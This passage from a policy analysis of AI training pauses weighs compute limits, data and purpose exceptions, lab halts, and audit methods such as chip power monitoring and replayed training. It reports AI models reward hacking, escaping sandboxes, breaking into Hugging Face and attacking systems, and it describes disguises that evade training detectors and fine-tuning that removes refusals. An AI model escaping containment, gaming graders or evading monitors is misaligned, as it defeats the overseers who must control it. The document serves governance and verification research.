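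In general, a run of size *C* after *t* years matches a run of size *C* × *gᵗ* today, where *g* is the yearly gain. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who found that the computation required had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Their range was five to 14 months, which is very wide for setting a legal limit. In January 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed that the gain had reached about fourfold a year.

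| Yearly gain | What a run of 10²⁴ FLOP matches after two years | Years until a run of 10²² matches today's 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 7.8 |
| 3 times | 9 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 |
| 4 times | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 |
| 5.3 times | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 |

The last column shows the biggest problem for MIRI's draft. If methods improved threefold each year, unreviewed runs would match the largest runs the draft now allows in just over four years. MIRI wants a halt that could last decades, so it would have to lower its limits unless progress in methods slowed greatly.

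There is some evidence that progress has been slower for small models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested many of the improvements behind the earlier estimate and found that much of the gain came from methods that help large models far more than small ones. A low limit should therefore erode more slowly, because developers working below it could not get the full benefit of those methods. But the experiments used models much smaller than a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce, so it is hard to say how much this would matter at that scale.

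Averages can also hide sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computation required by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery during a pause could make a limit obsolete before officials noticed. A completely different approach to AI might need so little computation that it would fall below any practical limit.

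If a government limits only the size of training runs, developers can still make progress through better algorithms. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that advances AI toward superintelligence, while trying to leave narrow applications alone. They say that research bans are normally a bad idea and admit that they are not excited about this one. So their defense of computation limits depends on a second rule that would be more intrusive and much harder to define than a numerical limit.

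Another answer is to keep lowering the limits. MIRI's draft lets a technical secretariat change them, and the American bill provides for yearly adjustment. To keep pace with a threefold yearly gain, the American secretary would have to lower the limit from 10²⁵ to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two. By then it would cover the run with 70 billion parameters in the first table. Each reduction would cover more companies, and they would have good reason to lobby against the next one. According to Wilkins, the secretary would have total authority to define advanced AI, so the secretary could also raise the limit if industry persuaded the department that the danger was smaller than it had seemed.

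Limits that keep falling would eventually become hard to enforce. After four years of threefold annual gains, MIRI's lower limit would have to fall to about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in three or four days. Scher and colleagues expect that if the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become powerful enough to be dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor them all and do not think it would be desirable to try.

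The best reason to use computation despite these problems is that officials can estimate it before a model exists, when they cannot yet test the model's abilities. Scher and colleagues argue that development has to stop before someone trains a dangerous model, because governments would then have to control its use as well. A limit can also be useful without measuring danger accurately. In MIRI's middle band, it only selects the runs for officials to review, and they can then examine the code and data and test checkpoints. This would give them a chance to stop an 8-billion-parameter model that turned out to be surprisingly dangerous.

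That defense works less well at the two ends. Below 10²² FLOP, nobody would be monitoring a run that turned out to be dangerous. Under the American bill, a company could stay just below 10²⁵ FLOP and train a model many times larger than MIRI would permit, without reporting its size to the government. A legislature that preferred the higher threshold could adopt MIRI's middle band and require a report and checkpoints for runs between, say, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. It would then learn how capable those models were becoming, which the secretary would need to know for each year's adjustment.

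## Permitting training runs by their data or purpose

A regulator that wants to treat a cancer model differently from a chatbot of the same size needs a criterion other than computation, such as the training data or the developer's intended purpose for the model. The United States briefly used training data as a criterion, but only to decide who had to file reports.

### The lower line for biological sequences

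President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing the most powerful models. They had to describe their training plans, how they protected their models' parameters and how the models did in safety tests. For most models, the duty began at 10²⁶ operations. For a model trained "primarily" on biological sequence data, it began at 10²³, a thousand times lower. (Biological sequences are strings of letters that stand for the building blocks of DNA, RNA or proteins.)

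Both figures were to apply only until the Commerce Department set its own. The department proposed a reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

A lower line for biology makes sense because sequence models are much smaller than the leading language models, but a good one might help someone design a virus. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released a month after the revocation, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Its training took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual formula, which is 22 times the biological line and about a 45th of the general one.

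Developers whose training runs crossed the order's threshold had to file paperwork. During a pause, the same threshold could instead be a limit on training runs, set lower for sequence data than for everything else. Developers would then have much more reason to dispute which side of it their runs fell on.

### Measuring "primarily" in a mixed dataset

The order did not explain how to measure "primarily." A dataset with 600 billion letters of DNA and 2 trillion characters of English is 23 percent biological if measured by characters. But models process data as tokens, and an English token covers about four characters, while many DNA models treat each letter as a token. Measured that way, the dataset has 600 billion tokens of DNA and 500 billion of English, so it is 55 percent biological. If the developer groups the DNA letters in sixes instead, the share falls to 17 percent.

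Developers often train on scarce data several times, which also raises its share of the training run. A dataset with 300 billion tokens of DNA and 700 billion of text is 30 percent biological. If a developer goes through the DNA four times and the text once, 63 percent of the tokens it trains on are biological.

The easiest way around the rule is to add ordinary text. Training a model with 20 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of DNA takes 1.2 × 10²³ operations, slightly over the biological limit. Adding 1.1 trillion tokens of web pages raises the total to 2.5 × 10²³, but DNA is now less than half of the data, so the limit becomes 10²⁶. The run is then well under the limit, although the model still trains on all the same DNA.

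A better rule would count only the operations spent on biological sequences, which are 1.2 × 10²³ in both versions. It would also cover some very large general models, so it would no longer single out specialized biological ones. A model with 400 billion parameters would exceed the threshold if it trained on 45 billion tokens of sequences, or 0.3 percent of a 15-trillion-token dataset. Covering such models may be right, since a model trained on both genetics and laboratory practice could be more useful to an attacker than one trained only on genetics.

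It would also miss biological knowledge in ordinary text. A language model can be trained on every virology textbook in print without much sequence data, and a novice may learn more from those textbooks than from a genome.

### What a data inventory can establish

A data inventory lists each dataset, its source, its size and how often the developer used it. A reviewer who can also search the data can look for the genomes of dangerous viruses or for text that another model wrote. Inventories and searches are most informative when the data are narrow and training starts from scratch. A model trained only on temperatures, wind speeds and air pressures cannot write software, however large it is. A run class for weather models could therefore rely heavily on the inventory, provided it required *only* weather data rather than *primarily* weather data.

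The inventory must also go back to the model's first training run. A developer could take a finished general-purpose model and train it further on only heart scans and cardiology notes. The inventory for the new run would be entirely medical, but the model would keep most of its other abilities.

Leaving data out offers weaker protection if someone can add it later. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), Black and colleagues fine-tuned the model on sequences from 110 viruses that infect people, and it became better at predicting human viruses it had not trained on. The original data inventory was accurate, but anyone with the parameters and a modest budget could change the model afterwards.

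An inventory is least useful for reinforcement learning, where much depends on how the software scores the model's attempts. Each set of tasks, with its tools and scoring, is called an environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company deliberately trained a large model on 80 real environments where models could earn high scores by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its sandbox, the isolated system meant to contain it, and attacked other systems. It would also give advice on building bioweapons if that satisfied the grader. The original model and several of Anthropic's public models behaved less badly in the same cybersecurity simulations.

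A list of those 80 environments might have looked harmless, because the problems came from flaws in the tasks and their scoring. The experiment used simulations and a deliberately bad selection, so it does not show how often this happens in normal training. But Anthropic found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments it was using for its production models this spring.

Developers may not know exactly what their models trained on, either. Anthropic discovered that in some runs it had accidentally trained on a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning the model produces before an answer. The company tries hard to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its reasoning. Even an honest inventory of training data compiled before the discovery would have been wrong.

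### The purposes in MIRI's draft

The draft agreement on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website instead allows exceptions by purpose. The international agency could authorize them for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities. Two-thirds of the Executive Council would have to vote for each exception, and the agency's director-general would have to judge that the work would be done safely.

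In the version by Scher and colleagues, the council starts with only the United States and China. With two members, a two-thirds vote requires both, so either could block a medical exception that the other wanted. They might also trade votes, with one accepting an exception for cars if the other accepts one for medicine. If the council grew to 15 members, ten votes would be enough, and neither country could block an exception alone.

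A carve-out could let developers exceed the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP under the agency's supervision, or it could create a presumption of approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. A carmaker that needed 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would want permission to exceed the ceiling, while a hospital group planning a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP could use the presumption.

Permission to exceed the ceiling matters much more, because it makes a forbidden run legal and the article sets no limit on that run's size. The presumption adds less than it seems to, because the draft already treats 30 days of silence as approval. Its main benefit would presumably be that the agency would need a good reason to refuse. The article does not make clear whether the hospital group would still have to submit its code and open its data to inspection.

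The draft is also unclear about repairs. It bans post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP, but the carve-out clause does not mention that limit. If a medical company needed 2 × 10²³ FLOP to correct dangerous advice from its model, the run would fall within the range for presumed approval but exceed the post-training limit. The council would need to say which provision prevails.

The three named purposes also differ in how dangerous the resulting models might be. A driving model that turns camera images into steering commands is fairly narrow, but driving models can also be built on general-purpose ones. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, built its research model EMMA on Google's Gemini. Models trained for safety evaluations can be the most dangerous of the three. Anthropic's experiment with the 80 environments had a safety purpose but produced a model that attacked simulated computer systems.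 An exception for that kind of work would need strict rules for containing the model and deciding what happens to it afterward.

### Declared purpose, technical restriction and later use

An exception for medicine could depend on what the developer says the model is for, what the model can do, or how people eventually use it. These can differ even when the developer is honest.

A company might want to train an assistant for hospital doctors. The model would have 70 billion parameters and train on 15 trillion tokens, so the run would need permission to exceed MIRI's ceiling. Only 1 percent of the text would be medical. The rest would be general text, because doctors write in ordinary language and a model needs a great deal of such text to learn to follow it. If the company had a signed contract with a hospital chain and a staff of doctors to test the answers, a reviewer would have good reason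 to accept that the purpose was medical.

The finished model is still a general language model that can write software and explain chemistry, because most of what it learned had nothing to do with medicine. The company might train it to refuse questions on other subjects, but someone with a copy of the parameters could try to train the refusals away. Doing so with 100 million tokens of examples would take about 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 0.5% of the level at which MIRI's draft requires a report. Refusing other subjects would also do little to stop the model answering dangerous questions that are medical, such as how a virus evades the immune system.

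A model that takes a chest X-ray and outputs the probability of each of 14 diseases is much more restricted. If it has trained only on labeled X-rays, it has no language ability to uncover. A regulator could permit this kind of model based on its inputs, outputs and training data, with little need to ask about the developer's intentions.

Later use is a separate problem because it may begin years after the training ends. For example, a larger firm might buy the hospital assistant's developer and use the model to write training text for a general chatbot and to help its engineers with code. The developer's declaration was true at the time, and the training run broke no rule. To prevent such use, the permission would have to include conditions that last as long as anyone keeps the model and bind any buyer, such as a ban on using its output to train other models.

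A regulator could give more relief to training runs with stronger restrictions on their data or purpose. It might let X-ray models exceed the ceiling under supervision, but give medical language models only a presumption of approval for runs below it. This would frustrate the hospital company, which has a good reason for wanting a bigger model. But the alternative is to let anyone with a hospital contract train a general model that the pause would otherwise forbid.

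### How the laboratories sorted their own work

Developers already sort training by activity when they decide what to stop. OpenAI described several halts after its models broke into Hugging Face in July, first in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and then in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic explained its summer pause in the post about the 80 environments. On November 30, its chief executive, Amodei, published an essay announcing a delay to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that pretraining of the next model would start in January instead of November.

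| Halt | What stopped | What continued | Basis for sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, immediately after the July break-in | Use of frontier models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Presumably runs without those abilities | Access to tools |
| OpenAI, for two weeks | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment | Other research and work on products | Intended release and type of training |
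| OpenAI, until August 28 | The largest planned frontier reinforcement-learning run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Size and type of training |
| Anthropic, for several weeks in summer | Higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for unreleased models | Presumably lower-risk environments | The company's assessment of risk |
| Anthropic, from November to at least January | Pretraining of the next model | Small-scale internal research and development | Stage of training |

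Tool access seems the easiest of these criteria to write into law, because an engineer can usually see from a run's settings whether the model can execute code or reach the internet. But those settings can be wrong. According to Anthropic, OpenAI's models escaped a sealed sandbox through an unknown vulnerability, and Anthropic's own models reached the internet because someone had misconfigured a testing environment. A permitted class for runs without internet access would have included both cases until someone noticed that the models had access.

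Whether a pause on models "intended for deployment" covers a model depends on the company's plans for it. The same reinforcement learning would be allowed on a model meant only for research, even if it were just as capable. OpenAI had no reason to cheat on a rule it had written for itself, but under a legal pause a developer could call its next product a research model and decide to release it later.

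When OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. Its new security requirements depended partly on what the model could do and whether the work involved cybersecurity. This is some evidence against relying on computation alone to decide which runs to permit, although OpenAI does not explain what made the smaller runs different.

In the quickest of the halts, OpenAI stopped the tool-using runs as a category, then reviewed the affected work individually to decide what could safely resume. Some of it restarted under new controls, while other work needed further changes. In August, a significant amount of work involving the Astra model was still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, but that work still had to meet the same security requirements. During a pause, a regulator could likewise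 review medical or safety training earlier than other runs while holding it to the same standards.

Anthropic had resumed most of its reinforcement learning by August 31. Some high-risk environments were still awaiting human review, and others needed better software for detecting escape attempts. In April, the company had frozen all changes to its production environments for about a month, when it was creating them faster than it could check them. An environment that needed fixing had to pass a new review before it could return to training. Even so, Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms and left flawed environments in use. These reviewers put some environments in the wrong category even though they had full access to the code and good reason to find the faults.

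### Who decided, and who could check

The companies made all of these decisions themselves. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that when OpenAI slowed work on Astra in early August, a White House official said the company had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release. Anthropic can extend its delay to pretraining if its security and alignment work is not ready in January, and it will decide what counts as ready.

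Companies also decided what to disclose. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and work on customer products continued, but outsiders could not easily check that claim against a list of the company's runs. Gina Neff, who directs a technology policy center at Cambridge, called OpenAI's announcement "the case for safety by press release," according to tbreak.

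Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, written by a software engineer, makes a similar complaint about Anthropic. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and nobody outside will see pretraining begin. The engineer still believes that Anthropic moved something. The company had mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on October 26, before selling shares to the public, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The filing is reasonable evidence of a delay, but investors can't tell from it how much training continued labeled as small-scale research. Neither Mynavi News nor Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) gives a size limit for that research.

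METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Tech Trenches. It studied how fast the company's models were improving, not whether particular runs had stopped, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Both companies have promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the promise but argues that the companies have not fully kept it, partly because they have intellectual property to protect.

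To check a voluntary delay, an outsider has to know when the company originally meant to start. A legal pause would avoid this difficulty, because an inspector would need to know only whether a prohibited run is taking place. But if the pause had an exception for small-scale or safety research, the inspector would also have to decide which runs qualify.

Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors, with an exception of this kind. During the wait, its staff may still use the model for security and safety research once the company has confirmed that it is safe to use internally. An engineer might use the model to find a flaw in the training software, and fixing that flaw would both block intruders and make the next model cheaper to train. For now, Anthropic decides whether that counts as security work. Amodei wants a law that would lengthen the wait to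 60 to 90 days. Under such a law, a dispute over one fix could determine whether a company had to do that work without its best model for up to three months.

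## What an auditor can check under each scheme

Under a trusted-developer scheme, an auditor judges a company, mostly from documents and interviews. Under a scheme that authorizes types of training run, the auditor checks individual runs, which also leave physical traces that an outsider can measure, such as the power that chips draw. Researchers made good progress with these measurements in 2026, but they tested them on a few chips or on simulated data.

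### Evidence about companies and evidence about runs

The first four rows of the table concern the developer, and the rest concern a run.

| Object | Evidence | Who holds it | Can an auditor check it before harm? | Main way to falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Policies, board minutes, interviews | The company | Yes | Write good policies and ignore them |
| Security | System settings, access logs, test break-ins | The company and its data centers | Yes | Tighten controls only for the audit |
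| Staff access | Permission lists, entry records | The company | Yes | Share accounts or leave people off the list |
| Past compliance | Incident reports, earlier audits, complaints | The company and the regulator | Only before later runs | Avoid looking for incidents or reporting them |
| Chips | Sales records, serial numbers, site visits | Manufacturers, buyers and data centers | Yes | Hide chips or rent them through another company |
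| Running time | Operating records, power readings | The data center, or an auditor with a meter | During the run | Alter the records or disguise the work |
| Code | The training program | The developer | Yes | Submit one program and run another |
| Data | The datasets and an inventory | The developer | Yes | Leave datasets out |
| Checkpoints | Saved copies of the parameters | The developer | During the run | Submit a checkpoint from another run |

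An auditor can finish most of a company audit before training starts. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes five security levels defined by the research institute RAND. He wrote that no company had reached the third, which is meant to stop criminal groups and disloyal employees. An auditor could test whether a company has reached that level by hiring people to break in, and the company could fix any weakness before it had a dangerous model that could be stolen.

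A developer's good result can soon be out of date. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades developers on safety, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh while Meta rose from sixth to fourth. A regulator that had vetted both companies on the previous edition's results would have ranked xAI above Meta, the reverse of their order in the new edition.

Evidence about a run is narrower than evidence about a developer, but it shows more directly whether the run is legal. If a class permits runs up to 10²³ FLOP and the auditor confirms that a run used 5 × 10²² FLOP, the run qualifies, even if the developer is careless in other ways.

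The auditor also has to look for undeclared runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), divides verification into checking that declared uses of chips follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. Authorizing trusted developers requires the second check as much as authorizing types of run does, because vetting five companies would not reveal a sixth that trains in secret.

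### Finding the chips

A chip inventory lists each AI chip, its owner and its location. New chips are fairly easy to add to the inventory. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) estimates that only about three factories make the main processors for these chips, so inspectors could track everything that leaves them.

Chips already in use are harder to find. Scher points out that one H100 draws about as much power as an average home, so a data center with 50,000 of them uses as much as a medium-sized or large town. He is much less confident about finding small data centers. Governments would have to rely on owners to report their chips, and use inspections and whistleblowers to catch those who didn't.

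An auditor can settle some cases with a chip inventory alone. A company with 100 H100s cannot perform 10²⁴ operations in a month, even with every chip at full speed. If the company has no access to other chips, the auditor can rule out a run of that size without seeing its code.

For larger companies, the auditor needs to know what the chips are doing. Belfield describes a proposal to send mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with an undeclared training run might not answer in time. The auditor would learn only whether the chip was in use, not what it was computing.

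### Operating records and power measurements

Nvidia's chips report their power use, temperature, memory use and other readings. For *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), Rahman and Tajdari collected these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. They used the readings to build software that detects training, and it classified 98.2 percent of runs correctly.

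The software also misclassified about 3 percent of other work as training. At that rate, a data center running 10,000 non-training jobs a day would get about 300 false alarms daily. Rahman and Tajdari also tried 20 ways to disguise training, testing the software each time on a disguise it had not seen. Five cut the detection rate below 90 percent, and the most effective cut it to 43 percent.

All of these results depend on the readings being genuine. A chip's owner controls the software that reports them and could replay old readings from permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say chips would need built-in protection against tampering.

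An auditor can avoid this problem by clamping a sensor around a chip's power cable. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp did this with one Nvidia H200. Their software used five-second recordings to distinguish training from other uses with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. They also tested four ways of disguising training. The software detected three of them at least 99 percent of the time, but the fourth only 48 to 88 percent of the time. Adding a test for the brief dip in power when the chip updates the model's parameters raised the detection rate for the fourth to at least 98 percent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

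Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same type of chip but needed no examples of hidden training. His software learned what the declared work looked like and raised an alarm at anything else. It detected all 188 episodes of hidden training in the test, usually within about three seconds, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate well, but if that rate is about right, 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour.

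This approach depends on the first recording of declared work being honest. If the operator secretly trained a model during the recording, the monitor could learn to treat training as normal. It would then miss later training, and the auditor would have no sign that anything was wrong. Kimpson suggests testing the monitor on known training work, but this did not expose every corrupted recording. He also used a small model, with 168 million parameters, and did not test the monitor against an operator who adapted to it.

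Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied using one power meter for a whole building to detect training, because putting a sensor on every chip would be a large undertaking. In a large training run, thousands of chips alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. A meter that takes two readings a second can detect this rhythm. In simulations, their method found at least 96 percent of undisguised runs, with false alarms for 1 percent of permitted work.

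The best of eight disguises hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but the method still detected at least 87 percent of the disguised runs over a full day. In small experiments, training an equally good model with this disguise also took 93 to 267 percent more computation. These figures need confirmation in a real data center. The method can flag other work with a similar rhythm as training.

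All four studies covered methods meant to distinguish training from other work. These methods are most useful where the operator has declared no training at all. A laboratory with trusted status trains lawfully every day, so they would flag it constantly, and they would flag a permitted safety repair as readily as a forbidden run.

Auditors could get more detail from devices that intercept data traveling between chips and compare it with the declared work, as Baker and colleagues describe, although the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware. A simpler option is to restrict the network itself. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside. The slow connections could carry a model's answers to users but not the updates that chips exchange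 during a large training run. This limit would become less effective if developers learned to train with less communication between chips.

### Repeating part of the training

An auditor can check how a developer trained a model by repeating part of the training. The auditor starts from a checkpoint, runs the declared code on the declared data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. If the developer secretly added data, the two should differ.

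Honest runs can also differ. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that the same computation can give slightly different numbers on different hardware. Chips round their results and may add numbers in different orders, so their rounding errors vary. An auditor who finds a small difference might not know whether it came from rounding or hidden data.

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, made training reproducible for a model with 1.6 billion parameters by fixing the order of every operation. They published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps of training. Anyone can now repeat a step on an ordinary computer and get exactly the same result. The main drawback is that training cost about five times as much as it would with standard software.

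Training the model on 400 billion tokens took about 3.9 × 10²¹ operations by the usual formula, less than half the amount at which MIRI's draft starts to require reports. If the method slowed a frontier run by the same factor of five, a run that normally takes three months would take 15, so developers would have good reason to resist such a rule unless the method became faster.

The auditor can repeat parts of the run instead of all of it. *ReplayAudit* (2026) studies whether a developer's sealed records of how the model changed during fine-tuning can help an auditor decide which parts to repeat. Because the developer seals the records in advance, it cannot rewrite them after learning which parts the auditor has chosen.

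An auditor who repeats a declared run cannot detect a separate run on other chips. Baker and colleagues would therefore have the auditor add up the computation in all the declared work and compare the total with an estimate of the chips' computation based on power meter readings. If the declared runs accounted for only 70 percent of the chips' activity, the auditor would ask about the rest.

### Computation, data and purpose

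Computation is the easiest of the three criteria to verify because it requires chips, electricity and time, all of which leave evidence outside the developer's control. An auditor's estimate of it would still have a wide margin of error, and the law would have to define which operations count.

An auditor who can repeat the training exactly can confirm that the developer used the declared data files, then search those files for anything forbidden. This requires the developer's full cooperation and slows training. None of the power studies tried to identify what data a model was training on, so an auditor using an outside power meter is unlikely to be able to distinguish weather records from virology papers.

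A training run's purpose is the hardest thing to verify. Two companies could run the same code on the same data, one to build an assistant for hospitals and the other to build a general chatbot, and every measurement would be identical. An auditor can look at contracts, staff and internal plans, but can't confirm from them how the company will use the model later.

### Auditing 20 runs out of 200

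Suppose a trusted developer conducts 200 training runs in a year and an auditor picks 20 at random. If one run broke the rules, the chance that the auditor picks it is 20/200, or 10 percent. If three broke the rules, the chance of picking at least one is:

1 − (180/200 × 179/199 × 178/198) ≈ 27 percent

Multiplied together, the fractions give the chance that all three violations fall among the 180 runs that nobody audits. This assumes that the auditor recognizes every violation it examines. If it misses one in five, the chance of finding a single violation falls to 8 percent, and the chance of finding at least one of three falls to 22 percent. Even a perfect auditor would have to examine 180 of the 200 runs to have a 90 percent chance of finding a single violation.

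If each review takes 30 hours, reviewing all 200 runs takes 6,000 hours and reviewing 20 takes 600. Trusted status saves 5,400 hours by leaving 180 runs unexamined, and any given violation has a 90 percent chance of being in one of them. The regulator could review every run instead, but that would take as much work as individual licensing. The developer would still benefit, because it could start each run without waiting for the review.

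The auditor could concentrate on the largest runs. If it examines the ten largest and picks ten of the other 190 at random, it will examine any violation among the largest but has only about a 5 percent chance of examining a given violation among the rest. A developer who knew this would probably hide forbidden work in a smaller run.

Continuous records offer a better compromise. Suppose software can compare the logs and power readings for each run with the developer's declaration, using half an hour of staff time per run. Checking all 200 runs takes 100 hours, and 20 full reviews bring the total to 700. If the software catches 80 percent of violations and full reviews catch every violation in the runs they cover, the chance of finding a given violation is 82 percent. The software would do much worse if the violation concerned the run's purpose, because the logs would look normal.

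Random audits can also deter violations that they would probably miss. If a developer expects to gain $50 million from a forbidden run and has a 10 percent chance of being caught, a penalty of more than $500 million would make the run an expected loss. Losing permission to train could easily cost a large laboratory that much.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Outside evaluators used to test most models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside laboratories with the same access as employees, so they can also check whether a company's monitoring covers all its models. Apollo is trying to become such an evaluator, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its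 point about timing seems right.

Anthropic announced in October that it had started giving METR this kind of access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has more limited access and needs approval to publish.

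METR's staff are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. The last restriction would complicate auditing a limit on computation, because an auditor who does not know how many parameters a model uses for each token cannot apply the usual formula and would have to estimate the size of the run from chips and running time. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also gives computation and training as examples of commercially sensitive information that the company cannot publish, and an auditor of run classes would need to see both.

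OpenAI's more limited pilot program is based on agreements it signed with four outside assessors on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised more in September.

Embedded evaluators could help most with audits of governance and security, because employees often know which rules their colleagues ignore, but this depends on employees being willing to talk. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes their account.

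### Illinois's annual audits and who pays the auditor

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed in July 2026, will require large developers to hire a third party to audit their compliance independently each year from January 1, 2028, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). These thresholds determine which models and developers the act covers and do not give anyone permission to train.

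The audits should still be useful practice for vetting trusted developers. *IL SB0315* (LegiScan, 2026) requires developers to follow safety frameworks that address cybersecurity, internal governance and the risks of using models inside the company. It also sets rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results.

An annual audit would be a slow way to enforce a pause, because a developer could finish a forbidden run in February and the auditor might not see it until the following winter. An employee might report it sooner. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the act creates confidential reporting channels and protects whistleblowers. The penalties are small for companies of this size. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million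 for later ones.

Under the act, developers hire their own auditors, and an auditor that wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic says its evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic, so it might meet Anthropic's standard but not the letter's.

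Registering auditors could help. Since 2002, accounting firms have had to register with a public oversight board before they audit companies listed in the United States. The board inspects their work and can bar them, and the law limits what other services they can sell to the companies they audit. Those companies still choose and pay their auditors. A pause law could go further by having the regulator assign a registered auditor to each developer and pay for the audits with a levy on all developers.

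Finding enough qualified auditors would be difficult. CNBC describes a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits, that the whole industry now wants to use. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) concludes that even California, whose frontier AI law does not require annual audits, will need to strengthen its supply of evaluation and assessment. Strict conflict-of-interest rules would shrink that supply, at least at first.

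### Trade secrets and rival states

Auditors often need to see the evidence that a developer most wants to keep secret. Within one country, the government can license auditors, have them work on the developer's premises and prosecute anyone who leaks. If the United States and China inspected each other's developers, each would have to assume that the other's inspectors might be spies.

The need for secrecy is a serious obstacle to repeating training runs, because whoever repeats a run has to hold its code, data and checkpoints. Scher and Thiergart propose using a data center that both sides trust to keep this material secret, but call this "a tall order." Ideally, both governments would inspect and guard the building, and only the result of comparing the repeated run with the original would leave it. Baker and colleagues say that small shared facilities of this kind still have to be built.

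Cryptography might eventually remove the need to share the files. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement about secret information without revealing the information. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a system that produces such a proof about a trained model in 41 to 59 seconds. An auditor can check the proof in less than half a second. The system is this fast because it proves only a single evaluation of the model, so it cannot confirm which data the developer used at each training step. Earlier systems did prove individual training steps, but they took longer to prove one step of a much smaller model.

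Power measurements reveal less than code or data, but Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that used physical signals from chips to work out a model's design and even its parameters. A fast sensor on each chip might therefore help a rival steal the model. A meter for the whole building that took two readings a second would presumably reveal much less, so rival governments might accept it first and allow closer inspection only after an alarm.

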